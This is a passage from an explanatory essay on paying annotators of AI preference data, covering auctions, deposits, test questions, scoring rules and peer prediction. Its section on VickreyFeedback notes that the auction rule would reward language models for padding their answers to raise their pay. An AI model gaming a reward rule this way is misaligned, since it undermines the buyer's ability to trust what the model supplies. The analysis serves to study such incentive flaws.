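The bonus must not depend on the winner's own bid. A buyer might use the bid to set the bonus because Rosa has said that reading costs her only $2, so a smaller bonus should be enough to make her read. A bonus of $6.67 with a deposit of $2.33 pays her an average of $3 for reading and $1 for guessing, so her average profit is $1 either way. If the buyer scales the bonus to the bid like this, a bid of zero brings her $3 whether she reads or guesses. Her average profit then depends on both what she bids and whether she reads.

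| | Reads | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bids $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Bids $0 | $1 | $3 |

A labeler can triple her profit by lying about her cost and then guessing the label instead of reading, even though neither lying nor guessing alone gains her anything. A designer who checks the bidding rule and the bonus separately would therefore find no fault in either. Setting the bonus from the auction price, which depends on other people's bids, prevents this combined deviation.

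### Why the deposit matters

Few freelancers would pay $5 for the chance to label two answers. Most buyers therefore work under limited liability, which means they can pay an annotator nothing but can't charge her. If the buyer drops the deposit and keeps the $10 bonus, an annotator earns an average of $8 by reading the answers and $5 by guessing.

If Tess truthfully bids $4, she loses the auction and gets nothing. By bidding below $3, she wins and can make $4 by reading or $5 by guessing, so she bids low and guesses. Rosa would still read, since that earns her $6. But anyone who wins can make at least $5, whatever reading would cost them. Every bidder therefore has reason to bid as low as the rules allow, and the buyer learns nothing from the bids.

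The auction would still work if bids could go below zero. Suppose the bonus stays at $10 and annotators bid for a base payment on top of it. Rosa can make $6 from the bonus, so she would pay up to $6 for the job. Tess can make $5 by guessing, so she would pay up to $5. Rosa therefore outbids Tess, and the deposit is the $5 that Tess would have paid. If bids can't go below zero, Rosa and Tess both bid zero, and the buyer can't tell them apart.

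No other bonus would solve this. To get someone with a cost of $3 to read, the buyer must pay at least $10 more for a right label than for a wrong one, because reading raises her chance of being right by only 0.3. If the buyer can't charge for wrong labels, a winner who guesses earns at least $5 on average, since half of guesses are right. The buyer could pay each loser $5 so that winning and guessing was no better than losing. With 100 bidders for 50 labels, that would cost $650, compared with $150 with deposits, and anyone who heard of the offer would have a reason to sign up just to collect the $5 for losing.

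Buyers face a similar problem with builders and other contractors. Lopomo and colleagues describe research on winning bidders who can declare bankruptcy instead of finishing the job. The contractors most likely to use that option value it most, so they bid most aggressively. Spulber showed in 1990 that damages for unfinished work can be key to getting the contract to the right firm. The deposit does the same for labels by making a bad outcome costly to the person who caused it.

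### A careful annotator can lose money

Even with the deposit, individual rationality now holds only on average. After the $2 that reading costs her, Rosa makes $3 on a label if she is right and loses $7 if she is wrong, which happens with one careful label in five. Over ten labels, she expects to make $10 but has a 12% chance of losing money overall. Pooling pay over many labels reduces this risk.

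The calculation also assumes that she is risk neutral (she cares only about her average pay). Suppose that losing a dollar bothers her twice as much as gaining one pleases her. An 80% chance of gaining $5 and a 20% chance of losing $5 is then worth $2 to her, not $3. That only just covers her cost, so she should bid $3 for work that costs her $2. The buyer would end up hiring people who don't mind risk, and they may not be the people with the lowest costs. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, allow for contractors who dislike risk, and find that the best linear contract balances motivating the winner, encouraging competition among bidders and sharing the risk.

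### What else the repair assumes

The buyer also has to know how accurate a careful annotator is. At an auction price of $3, an annotator who is right 90% of the time would receive $4 on average, so she should bid $3 even if reading costs her $4. An annotator who is right 70% of the time would receive $2 on average, so she should bid $3 if reading costs her $2. These bids are useful, though not truthful. Both annotators spend ten cents per percentage point of accuracy above chance, and both bid the same amount. If annotators know their own accuracy, the buyer could therefore rank them by their cost per point without measuring their accuracy first.

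A bigger problem is that annotators may do better than chance without reading. Suppose the longer answer is the right one 60% of the time. An annotator who always picks it would make an average of $1 per label under the original contract. To cut that to zero while still paying an average of $3 for reading, the buyer would need a bonus of $15 and a deposit of $9. If annotators can copy a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, the bonus rises to $60 and the deposit to $45. If the chatbot is as accurate as a careful reader, no bonus can make reading the better choice, and the buyer could get equally accurate labels by asking the chatbot directly.

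The buyer must also check the labels honestly. It saves $10 whenever it marks a correct label as wrong, and the annotator may have no way to prove the label was correct. Economists call this double moral hazard, because both sides can take hidden actions after the auction. According to *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026), researchers have barely explored auctions with linear payments in this situation.

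A label that matches the buyer's key isn't necessarily honest. The bonus pays Rosa for matching the key, so if she prefers the first answer but expects the key to favour the second, she has reason to click the second. This may do little harm on factual questions, since her best guess at the key is usually her best guess at the truth. But on questions of tone or tact, the buyer would be paying her to report what she expects the key to say, even when she disagrees with it.

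### An early auction for preference data

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) proposed an auction for building preference datasets, in which language models bid to sell answers. Four models each answer the same instruction and state the quality of their answer. Zhang and Duan assume that quality is proportional to length, so the stated quality is the number of tokens. The buyer takes the two longest answers as a training pair and pays both models according to the length of the second-longest.

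They describe truthful bidding as a dominant strategy, citing standard VCG auction theory. But under their rule, unlike in VCG, a winner's own answer can set its pay. Suppose the four answers have 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens. The first two win, and each earns 300 units because the runner-up's answer has 300 tokens. The runner-up could earn 399 by padding its answer to 399 tokens, and the third model could win a place by padding its answer to 301. As long as padding costs less than it earns, every model has an incentive to write longer answers.

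The model with the longest answer may also lose money. If each token costs one unit to produce, the winner spends 400 units and receives 300, so individual rationality fails. The two losing models have already written their answers and receive nothing. Bu and colleagues analyse this kind of sunk cost.

Unlike sellers in a truthful auction, the models don't report their costs. They report only a quality, and they benefit if the buyer thinks it is high.

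The experiment didn't test any of this, because no model bid. Zhang and Duan used UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of 63,967 instructions with four answers to each. GPT-4 had rated the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instruction. The researchers took the average rating as the stated quality, assuming that sellers report truthfully, so length played no part in the selection. Each pair in the ordinary version of the data contains the best answer and one of the other three chosen at random, while each pair in the auction version contains the best and the second-best.

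Zhang and Duan trained a small language model on each version of the data and had GPT-4o compare the results. With a quarter of the data, the auction version produced the better model. With all the data, the ordinary version began to do better, perhaps because its pairs were more varied and included more bad answers to learn from. Zhang and Duan then gave up to 1.5 times the normal weight to pairs with a large gap in quality, after which the two versions performed roughly equally.

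Pairs in the auction version cost more on average, since good answers tend to be longer, but they still produced the best model for a budget of about 15 million tokens. That is useful evidence about which pairs to train on when money is short, and a buyer could apply it without holding an auction. The auction in *VickreyFeedback* also sets no price for judging which answer is better. Zhang and Duan don't count the cost of those judgements, which GPT-4 had supplied with no incentive to save effort or misreport.

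## Can questions with known answers make careful labelling pay?

The bonus and deposit that kept Rosa reading depended on the buyer knowing the right label for every item. A buyer who knew them all wouldn't need annotators, but a buyer can know a few. It can mix those items in with ordinary work as test questions, to check whether annotators are being careful. If annotators can't tell which items are tests, they have to treat every item as a possible test.

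If one label in 25 is a test, the buyer can multiply the bonus and the deposit by 25 without changing average pay. Rosa's bonus goes from $10 per label to $250 per test, and her deposit goes from $5 per label to $125 per test. Her pay then depends on far fewer answers, so luck matters more.

### Why preferences are harder to test than pictures

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends test questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. A wrong answer about whether a photograph contains a bicycle is good evidence of carelessness, but an annotator who picks the "wrong" one of two poems may just have different taste. When opinion on a test question is evenly divided, a coin toss does as well as careful reading. If annotators can spot the tests, they can be careful only on those.

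But comparisons that everyone agrees on often need the least reading. Suppose careful readers get 98% of these tests right and skimmers get 90%. By the formula for Rosa's contract, a price of $3 a label then requires a bonus of $37.50 for each checked label instead of $10.

A buyer with only a few test questions has to reuse them, and annotators who talk to each other will learn to recognise them. The same paper suggests having a few dozen to a hundred test questions, and mentions software that makes new ones by altering items that people have already labelled.

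### Paying for a stated probability

A click shows only which answer the annotator thinks is more likely to be right. To learn how sure the annotator is, a buyer can ask her for a probability, but needs a payment rule under which she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she believes. Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts.

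Suppose an annotator states a probability q that the first answer is the right one. If the most she can earn is B, the quadratic rule pays her

B × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the first answer is right

B × (1 − q²) if the second answer is right

If her true belief is p, her average pay is

B × (1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²) = B × (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²)

Only the last term depends on what she states, and it is zero when q = p. With a maximum payment of $1 and a true belief of 70%, she averages 79 cents by stating 70%, 75 cents by stating 50% and 70 cents by stating 100%. A simpler rule might pay her q dollars if the first answer is right and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong. She would then average 58 cents by stating 70% and 70 cents by stating 100%, so she would always claim to be certain.

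The quadratic rule also rewards reading, but only weakly. An annotator who reads nothing can state 50% and collect three-quarters of the maximum payment whatever the answer is. If reading would make her 80% sure, it would raise her average payment to 84% of the maximum. To cover a $2 reading cost, the maximum must be at least $22.22, and the buyer then pays $16.67 to someone who reads nothing. A plain bonus for the right click could be as low as $6.67, and a guesser would average $3.33. Honest probabilities are therefore expensive to buy unless annotators can leave a deposit.

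In 2016, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed another payment rule, which encourages workers to skip questions they are unsure about. It multiplies pay instead of adding to it. Suppose pay starts at $1 and there are ten test questions. Each right answer raises the total by 25%, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 80% sure, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Someone who guesses all ten averages less than a cent, even though nobody has paid a deposit. Someone who is 95% sure of every answer averages $5.58 but has a 40% chance of getting nothing. This is harsh for preference labels, where a careful person can easily disagree with the buyer once in ten questions.

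### A bonus for passing a batch

A pass mark below 100% is more forgiving. Suppose Rosa labels 500 comparisons, including 20 tests, and earns a single bonus if she gets at least 14 tests right. Careful readers are right 80% of the time and guessers 50%, as before, so a careful reader passes 91% of the time and a guesser 6%. A bonus of $1,642 pays a careful reader $1,500 on average, or $3 a label, and a guesser 19 cents a label. When the buyer checked and paid for each label separately without a deposit, a guesser made $5 a label. Pooling the tests therefore removes most of the profit from guessing, even without a deposit. The drawback is that if Rosa reads all 500 comparisons carefully, at a cost to her of $1,000, she still has a 9% chance of being paid nothing.

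More tests can make the labeller less careful. With 20 tests, her best plan is to read nearly everything. With 100 tests and the same 70% pass mark, a careful reader is almost certain to pass, so she can skip some of the reading with little risk of failing. If the buyer still pays careful readers an average of $3 a label, she does best by reading about 89% of the comparisons and guessing the rest. To prevent this, the buyer has to raise the pass mark as it adds tests.

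*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how much the buyer loses from this easing off. The annotator, who dislikes risk, now chooses η, the share of comparisons she labels carefully, and tosses a coin for the rest. The paper measures the buyer's shortfall against the contract the buyer could write if it could see η. With n test questions, this shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and like 1/n under a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average score. No contract has a faster rate than the linear one. Going from 100 test questions to 10,000 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 14 with the bonus and 100 with the linear contract.

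The bonus does worse because the buyer has to set the pass mark just below the quality they want. Good annotators then sometimes fail through bad luck, so the buyer has to pay them more to accept that risk. If annotators could only be fully careful or fully careless, the buyer could set the pass mark safely between the two, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* extends the result for bonuses to other kinds of score. It still favours a bonus over linear pay, arguing that a pass mark gives the buyer clearer control over the quality annotators choose. These rates leave out constant factors, so a buyer with 50 test questions can't use them to tell which contract is better.

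### Checking annotators against an expert or themselves

Some checks reveal much more than others. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the first of two answers, and an expert is also 70% likely to prefer it. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. In general, *How Humans Help LLMs* gives the chance of agreement as

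(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are and how well the expert's tastes match the annotator's. In this example c is 0.16. On three of the four public datasets in the paper, a buyer would need roughly 100 to 500 checks to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence, even with better information than any real expert has. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, the buyer might as well ask the expert to do the labelling.

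The paper's alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they give the same label. The formula is the same, but c now depends only on how often a careful annotator changes her mind. In one of the paper's simulations, c is 0.98, which means a careful annotator repeats her choice 99% of the time.

This seems too optimistic. The ten people who judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries again after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were careful both times, c is 0.36, and a buyer would need about 30 times as many repeats as in the simulation to measure an annotator's quality equally well. By the same reasoning, c is 0.43 for the experts who agreed with each other on 71.4% of research reports. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but these figures give little reason to assume that checking annotators against themselves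 works better than checking them against each other. Repeating the questions sooner would raise c, partly because people would remember what they clicked.

The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random, but an annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers by always picking the longer one.

### Choosing test questions with a reward model

A buyer can use a reward model to find test questions among unlabelled comparisons. The buyer keeps the comparisons whose Bradley-Terry probabilities are furthest from 50%, and experts can then remove any bad ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* tested this on six public datasets. On most of them, the reward model's most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded preferences over 90% of the time.

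They then recruited 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific to choose the safer of two answers. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were tests, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both tests right. For 45 people, the tests looked like ordinary comparisons, while the other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy, failed | Gap |
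|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that the ordinary-looking tests are better at picking out good annotators. That is plausible, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, a difference of four points between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered a bonus, so the trial can't show whether it made anyone more careful. The seven other pairs had fairly clear answers too, so it is still unclear how well the tests predict care on close calls.

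### Using two unequal models as the check

ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but the company can't add test questions to their conversations or ask them to label everything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with models of unequal quality. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, an attentive user should choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and someone who clicks at random in about 25.

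Cai and Li's algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users. It uses that guess to estimate how attentive each user is, updates the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. The company can then drop the least attentive users before training.

The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. Dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by between one and six percentage points in the four main tests. In one case it rose from 58% to 64%, while filtering by the users' true attentiveness raised it to 67%. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model.

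In the simulation, a reward model made the attentive choices and the rest were random. Real users are harder to classify, because someone who reads carefully and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time looks the same as someone clicking at random. Cai and Li use their estimates only to filter data, but they suggest that companies could reward attentive users with credits or badges. Those rewards would give users a reason to learn to recognise the stronger model's answers and choose them.

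### Does paying for quality change how people work?

Experiments on simpler tasks have had mixed results. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, completed more tasks when each paid more, but the quality of their work didn't improve. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers under several pay schemes on a difficult task, and found that buyers can use pay to trade quality for speed.

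Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested pay that depends on quality. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread it for 50 cents each. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, but so did workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally.

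The reason may be that buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work and not pay for it. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and those with the unconditional $1 found 1.3 fewer. An apparently flat payment may therefore reward quality, and a larger payment gives workers more to lose. The conditional bonus still cost the buyer less for the same improvement, because only some workers earned it. But the improvement was small for a bonus that could triple a worker's pay.

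The size of the bonus matters. Ho and colleagues found that small bonuses had little or no effect. They suggest that this explains the disappointing result of an earlier experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, in which workers could earn only three cents on top of 30. That experiment compared 14 incentive schemes. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the best two raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08 in the control group. Both scored workers against one another instead of against an answer key.

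Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that quality bonuses helped only where workers who spent more time did better work. Before offering a bonus, a developer could check whether slower annotators do better on its test questions. The check wouldn't be conclusive, since slower annotators may also be more skilled. It would still be worth doing, because none of these experiments involved preference labels.

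### When an AI can do the labelling

Test questions chosen by a reward model are unlikely to catch annotators who break the rules by using a chatbot, because a comparison that is very easy for one model will usually be easy for another.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study a setting where the buyer provides the AI. The AI suggests a label, and the annotator either checks it or accepts it unchecked. Suppose checking costs her $2 and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking raises her chance of submitting the right label by 0.25, so the buyer must pay at least $8 per right label to make checking worthwhile for her. The minimum rises to $40 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and to $200 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At these two lower error rates, almost all of the money pays for labels the AI would have got right without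 her.

Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that if pay depends only on which labels are right and can never be negative, it must rise without limit as the AI's error rate p approaches zero. Under linear pay rules, average pay grows at least as fast as 1/p. Their bound for other rules is weaker, growing like the logarithm of 1/p when annotators care only about average pay.

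The proof keeps the number of checked labels fixed while the AI improves, but a buyer might be able to check more. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the buyer could offer $1,500 for a batch of 500 labels, paid only if every label is right. An annotator who copied the AI would be paid less than 1% of the time, so one who could catch every error would do better to check every label, and the buyer would spend only $3 a label. This would move the expense from paying annotators to finding the right answers, because the buyer would need to know all 500, or about 5,000 if the AI were wrong once in a thousand.

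Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. For a small share of items with known answers, which they call sentinel tasks, the buyer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus to annotators who correct it. If one label in ten is a sentinel and the bonus is $30, an annotator who checks everything averages $3 a label, and one who accepts every suggestion gets nothing. These amounts don't depend on how accurate the AI is, and the scheme needs no deposit.

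When there are only two possible answers, an annotator could correct every sentinel without reading, and also average $3, by always clicking the answer the AI didn't suggest. The model in the paper doesn't include this strategy. A buyer could close the loophole by using correct suggestions in half of the tests and paying the same bonus on both kinds. An annotator who always accepted or always contradicted the AI would then earn only half the bonuses. To make checking worth its $2 cost, the buyer would have to pay careful annotators at least $4 a label on average, twice the minimum with sentinels alone. The $4 minimum still wouldn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

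Sentinels also use up paid labelling time without producing new labels, and they work only if annotators can't recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look like any other mistake, or altering its suggestions in plausible ways. A very accurate AI makes few mistakes to reuse.

The researchers combined sentinels with a method for choosing which items to label. They estimate that this would cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on data from a post-election survey and 70% on protein data. No annotators took part, and the researchers calculated how much effort people would make from the same assumptions they used to design the payments. The estimated savings are therefore only as reliable as those assumptions.

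An annotator who uses her own chatbot in another window is a harder case, because the buyer can't plant errors there. The buyer would instead have to find comparisons that chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. Yin and colleagues warn that items selected this way may not represent the work as a whole. Such items will also become harder to find as chatbots improve.

A buyer may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth paying for. At a 1% error rate and $2 per check, finding one error costs $200 on average. Checking is more worthwhile when errors are very costly, or when the buyer wants to know what people think and not just what an AI predicts they will think.

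### Whose answer is the right one?

A careful annotator with unusual tastes can lose money on test questions. Suppose she reads as carefully as Rosa but gets only 70% of the tests right because she often disagrees with the buyer's key. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, she earns the $1,642 bonus 61% of the time. Her average bonus is $999, but the reading costs her $1,000, so she has a reason to leave or to click the answer she expects to be in the key. If she can't tell which comparisons are tests, she would have to predict the key on all of them.

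The best reply is to use only test questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and to tell annotators so. An annotator who reads a pair of answers and finds it a close call then knows it isn't a test, so she gains nothing by hiding her opinion. The bonus still gives her a reason to read the answers, because she can't recognize a close call without reading them.

But the buyer still has to decide whose agreement counts. A reward model's confidence comes from earlier annotators' labels, and if those annotators mostly shared one outlook, the model may be very confident about questions that would divide a wider group. Annotators in the Prolific trial chose which answer was less likely to "harm or offend society", and people differ about what is offensive.

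Self-consistency checks avoid this problem because they don't need an answer key. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes would do as well as Rosa. A buyer could combine the two methods by repeating some close calls and choosing test questions where the shorter answer is clearly better, to catch people who always pick the longer one. Even then, an annotator wouldn't earn more by giving her real opinion on a close call, because she could report the opposite both times and still be consistent.

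## Can annotators be paid by comparing their labels with one another?

A buyer without an answer key can ask two people to label the same comparison and pay each based on how the two labels compare. Economists call this peer prediction. The simplest version pays both when their labels match. According to Niklas Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), von Ahn and Dabbish were the first to use it, in a 2004 computer game where two players saw the same picture and scored by typing the same description.

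Paying annotators when their labels match can reward honesty. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a person's own opinion leads her to think that an honest peer has a 70% chance of sharing it. She then does best by reporting that opinion, since she expects the other answer to match only 30% of the time.

An annotator who is paid for matching a peer can earn more by lying when she knows that her view is unusual. Suppose Vera is comparing a blunt answer with a gentle one. Everyone knows that either 10% or 40% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, depending on the pair, and that the two cases are equally likely. Vera prefers the blunt answer, so she considers the 40% case four times as likely as the 10% case. She puts the chance that a peer agrees with her at 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If a match pays $10, she averages $3.40 by reporting her view and $6.60 by reporting the opposite.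 Similarly, in Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx".

Annotators can also match without reading anything. If they all click the first answer every time, each earns $10 per label. The experts who had to read research reports and agreed on 71.4% of them would have averaged $7.14.

### From matching to predicting

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each label as a forecast of a peer's label. The buyer has to know the same odds as the annotators, so that it can work out what each label implies. Someone who prefers the blunt answer expects a 34% chance that a peer will choose it, and someone who prefers the gentle answer expects a 22% chance that a peer will choose the blunt one. When Vera clicks an answer, the buyer enters the matching forecast for her and scores it against the peer's label with a proper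 scoring rule. The quadratic rule, with a maximum of $10, gives the following payments.

| Vera clicks | Peer clicks blunt | Peer clicks gentle | Vera's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt (forecast 34%) | $5.64 | $8.84 | $7.76 |
| Gentle (forecast 22%) | $3.92 | $9.52 | $7.61 |

The first average is 0.34 × $5.64 + 0.66 × $8.84. Vera now earns slightly more by being honest, even though she still expects most peers to disagree with her.

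The extra pay for reading is tiny, though. An honest reader earns on average less than 4 cents more than an annotator who skims only enough to see which answer is gentler and always clicks that one. To cover a reading cost of $2, the buyer would have to raise the maximum payment to about $556.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) names two weak points of the method. First, an annotator's opinion must carry some information about her peer's, or a fixed answer does at least as well as an honest one. Second, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If everyone always clicks the gentle answer, each gets $9.52, compared with an average of $8.15 when everyone is honest.

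### Asking what other people will say

Few buyers know the odds that this method needs. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets them from the annotators by asking each one two questions: which answer she prefers, and what share of the others will choose each answer. It scores her predictions for accuracy, and scores her own choice by

ln(share of people who made that choice ÷ average predicted share)

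The average here is a geometric mean. A choice scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In Vera's case, people who prefer the blunt answer predict that 34% will choose it, and the rest predict 22%.

| | 40% really prefer blunt | 10% really prefer blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for blunt | 26% | 23% |
| Score for choosing blunt | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for choosing gentle | −0.20 | 0.16 |

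Vera thinks the first column is four times as likely as the second, so she expects to average 0.17 by choosing blunt and −0.12 by choosing gentle. Her own taste is evidence that the taste is more common than other people realise, and the rule pays for choosing an answer that is more common than people expect.

The serum needs a crowd large enough to give steady percentages, but a buyer of preference labels often has only two or three people per comparison. Later versions work with three people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses one of these versions as a reward for training a language model, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also applies peer prediction to models instead of people. The serum also doubles the number of questions, and Lehmann notes that it has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as the honest one.

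A buyer who drops the second question and doesn't know the odds still has to assume something about annotators' beliefs. *Peer Truth Serum* explains that no rule that collects only labels can make honesty the best strategy for every set of beliefs annotators might hold.

### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler fix for annotators who label many items. An annotator earns a bonus if her label matches a peer's label on the same item, and pays a penalty of the same size if it matches the peer's label on a different item. If everyone always clicks the first answer, no one gains anything, because the penalty cancels the bonus every time.

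The subtraction also protects Vera. A randomly chosen peer clicks "blunt" on 25% of the other pairs of this kind. If Vera reports "blunt", she expects a 34% chance of a match on this pair and a 25% chance on another pair, a difference of +9 points. If she reports "gentle", the chances are 66% and 75%, a difference of −9 points. At $10 a match, she gains 90 cents on average by reporting honestly and loses 90 cents by hiding her view.

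An annotator who always clicks the gentler answer scores zero on average against honest peers, and one who reads and reports honestly averages 4.5 points over all pairs. A bonus of about $44 would therefore cover the $2 cost of reading, which is still a large stake for one label but much less than $556.

With two possible labels, honest labeling by everyone now pays more than any other equilibrium, except one in which everyone reverses every label. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to more labels, such as a five-point scale. Their rule, Correlated Agreement, counts two labels as a match if that pair occurs on the same item more often than chance would produce. Under this rule, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy of labeling items without examining them.

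That guarantee is a little weaker than the one for two labels. If "slightly better" and "much better" tend to occur together, they count as a match, and an annotator who swaps them loses nothing. This may not matter to a buyer who reduces both to a chosen answer and a rejected one. Learning which pairs count as matches is a bigger burden because each person must label many items, as *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) points out.

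### Using a third answer

These multi-task rules assume that the items are interchangeable, like photographs drawn from one pile, but comparisons often aren't. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C as well. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to build a payment rule for preference labels.

Suppose Rosa compares A with B. The buyer finds a third answer, C, that one peer has compared with B and another has compared with A. Rosa earns a bonus if C beats the answer she rejected, and pays an equal penalty if C beats the answer she chose. In the paper's notation, each label is 1 or −1, and her payment is

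s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

where s₁ is her label, s₂ is the label for C against B, and s₃ is the label for C against A. In each case, 1 means that the first-named answer won. The payment is 2, 0 or −2, and the buyer can multiply it by any amount.

Rosa's preference for A suggests that A is strong and B is weak, so an unknown third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose all six rankings of the three answers are equally likely at first, and careful annotators get each pair right 80% of the time. If Rosa reads and prefers A, she should expect a 56% chance that the first peer picks C over B and a 44% chance that the second picks C over A. The stakes below are just high enough to cover her $2 reading cost.

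| What the peers report about C | Rosa receives | Chance if she reads | Chance if she guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats only the answer she rejected | $16.67 | 28% | 22% |
| Beats both or neither | $0 | 56% | 56% |
| Beats only the answer she chose | −$16.67 | 16% | 22% |

She averages $2 by reading and nothing by guessing. If she read and then reported the opposite, she would lose $2 on average.

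The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority must prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, it gives A a 73% chance of beating B, B a 73% chance of beating C, and A an 88% chance of beating C. The proof also assumes that the answers look alike before anyone compares them, and that all annotators have the same probability of preferring one answer to another.

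Under these conditions, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that reporting honestly is strictly best for an annotator whose peers are honest. They also show that honesty has only two alternatives among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Everyone can ignore the answers, in which case the bonus and penalty cancel out on average, or everyone can reverse their labels, which pays the same as honesty because reversing all three labels leaves the payment unchanged. They also prove that no essentially different payment rule works in every case where the first peer is more likely than the second to match.

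The buyer needs at least three answers to a prompt and labels for every pair of them. Adding the missing comparisons makes the job at most six times as large. This is a real expense for a buyer who generates only two answers per prompt.

Limited liability is a problem here too. Chen, Feng and Yu suggest adding 1 to every payment so that none is negative, but the payments can be −2, 0 or 2, so the buyer has to add 2. At Rosa's stakes, this adds $16.67 to the payment for each label. A reader then averages $18.67 per label, and a guesser averages $16.67 without doing the work.

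The researchers tried the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, averaging 100 calculated payments for each person. More than three-quarters had a positive average with their real rankings, against about half when random labels replaced everyone's. Nobody was actually paid, so the test can't show how people respond to the rule. Although the researchers had chosen people of similar age, sex and region to limit differences in taste, up to a quarter still gained nothing. Chen, Feng and Yu accept that the assumptions can fail on polarised questions. In their example, an early adopter of phones may earn more by misreporting her taste when her pay depends on two people who like familiar technology.

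### When plain agreement is enough

Vera hid her view because she saw that one answer was blunt and knew how people generally feel about bluntness. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, study the opposite case, where nothing distinguishes the answers beforehand. Each annotator's impression is then more likely to match the true order than to reverse it. In the example with 80% accuracy, a peer agrees with Rosa 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whichever answer she prefers, so paying for plain agreement is enough to encourage honest labels.

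In their rule, annotators rank several answers, and each annotator's ranking is compared with a peer's. She earns a point for every pair of answers they put in the same order and loses a point for every pair they order differently. If their rankings of four answers differ on one of the six pairs, she scores 5 − 1 = 4. If the others are honest, an honest ranking gives her the best chance of reaching any given score, as well as the highest average score. She therefore has no reason to lie, even if she dislikes risk or the buyer pays a single bonus for reaching a pass mark.

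Most peer-prediction rules ensure only that honest labels earn the highest score on average. A stronger guarantee is that honesty gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that a buyer can get this guarantee by turning scores into chances of winning a fixed prize. But pay then depends more on luck, so it often follows the quality of the work less closely.

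*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* suggests shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each annotator to stop everyone from clicking the first one. If annotators can't refer to a shared order, they all earn more by being honest than by any other joint strategy except reversing every ranking. But shuffling wouldn't stop them from all choosing the longest answer. Rewriting the answers to equal length might, but it could change the tone or detail that the buyer wanted people to judge.

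### Effort and honesty in one model

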